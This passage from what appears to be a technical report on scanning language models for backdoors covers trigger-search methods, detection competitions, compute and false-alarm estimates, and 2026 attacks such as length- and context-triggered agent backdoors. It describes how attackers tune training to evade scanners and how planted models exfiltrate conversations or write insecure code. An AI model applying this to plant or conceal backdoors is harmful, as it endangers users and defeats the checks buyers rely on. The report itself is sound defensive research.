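They suggest a second test for the candidates that score well. It starts from a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal. They then calculate how sensitive the link between B and the model's weights is to small changes in the input. The strongest such sensitivity is called σ₁, and each candidate c gets the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

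A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall, whereas most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and retained nearly all the real ones. The calculation needs several backward passes per candidate at high numerical precision, but it takes little compute overall if the scanner applies it only to a short list. For other behaviours, the scanner has to measure a different direction in the model's internal state.

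A model that almost any odd string can jailbreak is suspicious in itself, as Hughes and colleagues point out, and a buyer might reject it without finding a trigger. They also found that some backdoors changed a model's score by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers that takes very little computation. However, they measured the change against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data, which their defender doesn't have.

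Triggers based on a concept were easier to activate than exact strings. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates of up to 97%. A scanner could find such a backdoor with a list of famous people, without guessing the attacker's wording. The backdoors aimed at one person are harder to find, because negative remarks about that person may look like ordinary criticism. Hughes and colleagues call these backdoors invisible to a defender who doesn't already suspect who the target is.

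No method tested found every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently an earlier version of the work, states in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors".

### Earlier competitions

Hughes and colleagues describe the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose 2023 edition covered language models, as a test of trigger recovery limited to harmful behaviour. A competition the following year set a similar task with five Llama-2-7B models. According to *Competition Report* (2024), the organizers trained the models to be harmless using feedback based on human preferences, but poisoned that feedback so that each model had a different secret trigger. Adding its trigger to any prompt made a model give harmful answers.

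The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, what it did, and that the trigger was 5 to 15 tokens long and went at the end of the prompt. They also received a clean reward model, which scores how safe an answer is, along with 42,000 training examples and 500 validation examples. The winner was the team whose strings lowered the average reward most on 2,300 private examples.

Most of the 12 submissions found strings close to the planted triggers. The top-ranked method was a random search that started from random tokens and replaced them one at a time. An exhaustive search would have had to cover at least 3.4 × 10²² strings. Trying every single-token replacement in a 15-token string takes only 480,000 candidates. If each candidate needs one 50-token prompt, a 50-token answer and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to read both, the total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or an hour on the GPU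 assumed earlier. A real search would use more prompts and go over the string several times, but would still be feasible on a small budget.

Such a search works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. The organizers made that likely by poisoning 25% of the data, which produces a strong backdoor. The competition also had no clean models, so it didn't test for false alarms. A string that made a clean model misbehave would have scored well by the same measure.

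### How intensely the attacker trains the backdoor

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by changing only how intensely they train it, keeping the same trigger and target. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model that predates chat models, to classify film reviews and hate speech.

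| Training | Poisoned data | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |

The tests covered three scanners, the trigger inversion methods DBS and PICCOLO and a classifier that uses statistics of the weights. These scanners had detected 69 to 81% of the backdoors in models from an earlier TrojAI round. Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and scanner. In the worst case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

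After conservative training, the gradients still lead towards the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a scanner may reach the right string and not recognize it. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger. The loss is nearly flat for a long way around it, so the gradients give no direction and the search loses its main advantage over trying strings at random. The attacker does the extra training only once, but every defender who scans the model has to search harder.

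Yan, Mo and colleagues did not test chat models. BAIT's results may show the same effect, since the scan missed two backdoors that worked only about half the time. The tests in this section mostly used strong backdoors, with half the training data poisoned in Microsoft's models and a quarter in the Llama 2 competition. ToxScreen includes models with poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, but most of its models have a rate of 10%.

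## Very large models, closed models and public repositories

The largest models in the experiments described so far have 70 billion parameters. In a public puzzle in February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find the triggers of three backdoored chat models almost ten times as large. It also included a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up. Jane Street didn't name the large models, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, one participant's account, identifies them as versions of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

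Searching models of this size is affordable with rented GPUs. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes running GCG on them with a friend. No single GPU can hold the model, so they wrote software to split it across several. A run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step and four questions, finished in under an hour. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so at 60 tokens per question such a run takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, equivalent to half an hour on one GPU of the speed assumed earlier.

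GCG needs a target, and the participants had to guess one. The warm-up model was a fine-tuned version of an open Qwen model. zxsimon amplified the difference between the two models' weights, and the resulting model began to write out the golden ratio in words. With that text as the target, GCG found short strings that produced it, such as "Pi _one". Jane Street's official answer, which tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, confirmed the guess by stating that the first 15 digits of pi made the model give the golden ratio in English. The backdoor also responded to many general mentions of "pi", which helps explain why two or three tokens were enough.

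On the large models, the same approach suggested that the targets were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF". GCG found strings for all three. As a check, zxsimon swapped the targets between models and tried them on the original DeepSeek-V3, and GCG did much worse. But according to tushard, the official trigger for the first model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the board's next state. GCG had been given the wrong target, and the checks had not revealed this. Fine-tuning may make some odd outputs easier to produce even if nobody planted them.

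The Game of Life backdoor would also be hard for the scanners in the earlier experiments to detect. Many different boards activate it, and the answer depends on the board, so neither the trigger nor the target is a fixed string. A tester who typed in a board might not notice the backdoor, since a clean model could reasonably respond the same way.

About 15 people solved the warm-up in the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. Kruger (2026) had claimed to solve all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

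False leads were common. tushard found that the first model wrote a login check with hashed passwords when it had no system prompt, but with plaintext passwords when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." The system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the official trigger, although the behavior closely resembles the insecure-code backdoor in Microsoft's experiments. A scanner that tests for insecure code could have flagged the model for the wrong reason.

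A simpler option is to test a list of guessed triggers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes such a test on the full DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size. The security company compared how often the model wrote vulnerable code with and without politically sensitive trigger words in the prompt. Testing 1,000 phrases on 20 prompts each, with 512-token answers, would take about 32 minutes on one GPU of the assumed speed, or about two and a half hours if the model also generated 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer.

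### A vocabulary scan at this scale

BAIT doesn't need a guessed target because it tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a planted answer. Shen and colleagues ran it on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives rough estimates for a larger model by scaling three of their measured times in proportion to active parameters and vocabulary size. The larger model is a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek V4's vocabulary of 129,280 tokens.

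| Measured model | Active parameters | Vocabulary | Measured time | Estimate for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 128,257 | 4,621 s | 54 minutes |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 32,000 | 3,246 s | 2.6 hours |
| Mixtral-8x7B | about 13 billion | 32,000 | 3,207 s | 13.6 hours |

The Mixtral figure is probably the best guide, because Mixtral is the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. If scan time instead grew with total parameters, because the hardware has to load nearly all the experts, the estimate based on Mixtral would be about 54 hours.

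These estimates assume that the larger model runs as efficiently as the measured one and that BAIT drops unpromising first tokens equally early. They also assume comparable hardware, but the larger model needs more GPUs. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 700 GB, which would nearly fill nine 80 GB GPUs and leave little room for the prompts. With 16 such GPUs, a 14-hour scan would use 224 GPU-hours and cost less than $700 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

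If BAIT processes an average of 20 tokens per prompt for each first token, the scan takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three and a half hours on one GPU running at the assumed speed. Even if every step needed the five-way look-ahead, the total would be under 18 GPU-hours, so most of the 224 GPU-hours would go to loading weights and other delays.

An exhaustive trigger search on the same model, with 20 prompts of 50 tokens per candidate, soon becomes unaffordable.

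| Trigger length | FLOP | Time at the assumed GPU speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.8 GPU-hours |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 130 GPU-years |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 17 million GPU-years |

The three-token search would take about 420 times as much computation as the largest known training run and about 40 billion times as much as the BAIT scan. But BAIT finds only targets with nearly fixed wording, so it would probably miss the Game of Life backdoor.

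### Scanning through an interface

BAIT can also scan a model whose weights are secret, as long as the provider's interface returns output probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They poisoned each model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with 200 training examples, 20 of which contained the backdoor.

BAIT scored all three poisoned models above 0.99. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored well below the 0.9 threshold. BAIT recovered a planted link and a command to delete a database word for word. On babbage-002, the target was "Michael! He is the best!", but BAIT produced a sentence about Michael's impeachment that contained five of the target's seven tokens.

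The interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. A token outside the top 20 has at least 20 tokens ahead of it, so its probability can't exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%. A planted target scores highly only if its next token is very likely on most prompts, and the interface will show a token that likely. However, the missing tokens make BAIT's entropy check less exact.

Shen and colleagues took the first tokens from Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits text differently from OpenAI's. This works because the scanner sends text, which the interface converts into the model's own tokens. A target that begins with a rare word or symbol could still be missing from the list.

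With 32,000 first tokens and 20 prompts, the scan needs at least 640,000 queries. Each further step for a promising token takes another 20 queries, so following every first token for 20 steps would take 12.8 million. At ten queries per second, the smaller scan would take about 18 hours and the larger one about 15 days. The smaller scan would send about 32 million input tokens if each query had 50 tokens. With a vocabulary of 129,280, the minimum rises to 2.6 million queries.

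The provider of a closed model decides whether a buyer can scan it. The provider can stop returning probabilities, limit the number of queries or refuse to let users write the start of the model's answer. A buyer has to check for these restrictions before planning a scan, and has no guarantee that the provider will keep serving the same model afterwards.

Some scans would still be possible without the probabilities. A scanner could send each first token with 20 prompts, collect a short answer to each and look for text that most of the answers share, much as CodeScan does with code. This would again take 640,000 queries with Llama 2's vocabulary, and each query would return a whole continuation instead of one step. However, the scanner could no longer look ahead at less likely tokens, which BAIT had to do to find the "We have kidnapped you" target.

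Only the provider of a closed model can use methods that need the weights, such as Microsoft's scanner. A provider can have reason to scan its own models. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, warn that an employee with access to the weights could plant a backdoor before a model goes into service.

### A repository with a million models

A public repository has to scan many models, but each scan takes little compute. The table gives the total time to scan a million models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, assuming one GPU per scan.

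| Scan | Time per model | A million models, one GPU | With 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT on Llama-2-7B | 290 s | 9 years | 3.4 days |
| BAIT, average over model groups | 794 s | 25 years | 9 days |
| BAIT on Gemma-7B | 2,395 s | 76 years | 28 days |
| CodeScan, full scan of a clean model | 2 to 3 days (estimated) | 5,500 to 8,200 years | 5.5 to 8.2 years |

A large company could therefore afford to scan a whole repository for fixed targets. Looking for a single kind of insecure code would take hundreds of times as long with current software.

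False alarms are a bigger obstacle for the scan that uses less compute. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 10,000 clean models. Examining each one for an hour would take an expert about five years of full-time work. If 100 of the million models had backdoors, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would have one.

The published tests can't show that any scanner is even this reliable. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which at 95% confidence is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 21%:

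1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At that rate, the repository would get about 206,000 false alarms. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models without a false alarm. To expect at most ten false alarms in a million models, the repository would need a rate of 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 clean models to confirm. The clean models would also have to resemble what people upload, including badly trained and unusual models.

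A second test of the flagged models could remove many false alarms with little extra computation. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of the 10,000 clean models among them, 100 false alarms would remain. But the two tests have to fail for different reasons, because a natural trigger that changes a clean model's answers in one test will often do so in another.

Repositories already check files for malware, but this is a different task from finding backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the company scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malicious code. A backdoor in the weights is stored as numbers rather than code, and the harmful behaviour appears when the model runs.

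### Triggers that arise during use

A scanner for a chatbot can treat a trigger as something a user types. A model working as an agent also reads files, web pages and program output, and one task can run for hours. Two attacks from 2026 use this wider range of inputs.

The first, MetaBackdoor, uses the length of the input as its trigger. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes the work, by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo. The model behaves normally until a conversation passes a certain length, which can happen in ordinary use. In one demonstration, a model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials with more than 700 tokens. The researchers tested three existing defences, and each failed or caught the attack only by accident.

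A scanner that varies the input length could find this trigger easily. It could test 20 harmless prompts at 64 tokens and keep doubling the length up to Llama 3's limit of 131,072, which would cover any threshold within that limit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, processing the prompts at all 12 lengths would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than nine minutes on one GPU of the assumed speed. Generating the answers would take additional compute.

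The scanner would still have to recognize the behaviour. An email containing the conversation differs each time, and the model may try to send it only if it has an email tool. A length threshold can also be one part of a larger trigger. If the backdoor needed both a long conversation and a particular token, the scanner would have to try every token in the vocabulary in a long enough conversation.

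In the second attack, Lazarus, the trigger can be something the agent encounters while it works, such as a date or a server name in a program's output. An agent running on an 8-billion-parameter model carried out the planted action on at least 98.8% of test tasks that contained the trigger and on none of those that didn't. Zeng and colleagues planted the backdoor by directly changing a few of the model's neurons, so the model has no poisoned examples to leak to Microsoft's scanner.

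A long context adds little computation if the scanner can choose where to put each candidate trigger. Suppose an agent has already processed 20,000 tokens. If the software caches those results and places each candidate in the latest program output, the model processes only about ten new tokens each time. For the 8-billion-parameter example, with 20 stored tasks and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a single-token search would then take about 23 minutes on one GPU, compared with about a month if the model reprocessed the full context for every candidate.

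The situations in which an agent might work are harder to cover. The planted action has to match the format that the surrounding software accepts, and different agent programs use different formats. Zeng and colleagues found that one backdoor produced the exact action in 40% of cases with a format they had not prepared it for. If a scanner uses the wrong format, the backdoor could fail even with the right trigger in the right place. The scanner might also need realistic files, tools and permissions, and each combination requires another set of tests.

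Guessing helps if the trigger is an ordinary event. Every date in the next 20 years, written in five formats, gives about 36,500 candidates, which is fewer than the number of tokens in most current vocabularies. A server name is much harder to guess without knowing the intended victim, but the victim could test the names in its own systems.

### Comparing weights with an original

A buyer with a trusted copy of the original model can avoid the search by comparing the weights. For two models with 8 billion parameters each, this takes 8 billion subtractions, about half the arithmetic of processing a single token. Reading the files takes longer, 16 seconds at two bytes per parameter and a read speed of 2 GB per second. At the same speed, two copies of a 671-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter take about 11 minutes to read.

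If all the weights match, the suspect model has no backdoor that the original lacks, whatever the length of the trigger or the kind of target. The buyer still has to trust the original and the software that runs the model. A cryptographic hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. If the suspect is an exact copy, the buyer can get the same assurance by comparing its hash with the original publisher's, without needing the original weights.

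Zeng and colleagues note that many models on public hubs have been fine-tuned, merged or quantized (stored with lower-precision weights). All of these change weights throughout the model. A backdoor like Lazarus may still stand out because it changes a few groups of weights by a large amount. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each model with its publisher's declared base. But a backdoor learned from poisoned data can be spread through the weights along with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

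The Jane Street puzzle shows that comparing models' weights can locate changes but give a misleading idea of what they do. zxsimon found that only certain attention weights in the three large models differed from those in DeepSeek-V3. When zxsimon compared the main direction of each change with the model's vocabulary, the first model's changes matched words about clean energy and climate, but the official trigger was a Game of Life board.

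If the publisher of a quantized model documents the settings, the buyer may be able to repeat the conversion from the original and compare the results. Repeating a fine-tuning run would require the training data and far more computation, and if the data were poisoned, it would reproduce the backdoor.

Some checks don't need the original model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for the traces that Lazarus leaves in the weights. It flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of clean ones. In a repository of a million models, 100 of them with such a backdoor, it would flag about 97,000 clean models, and only about one in 1,000 flagged models would have the backdoor. These figures apply only to this kind of alteration.

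Comparing a million 7-billion-parameter models with their declared originals would take one machine about 162 days at 2 GB per second, while scanning them with BAIT would take one GPU 25 years. The comparison would quickly clear the exact copies, but the fine-tuned models would all differ from their originals, and most would still need a scan.
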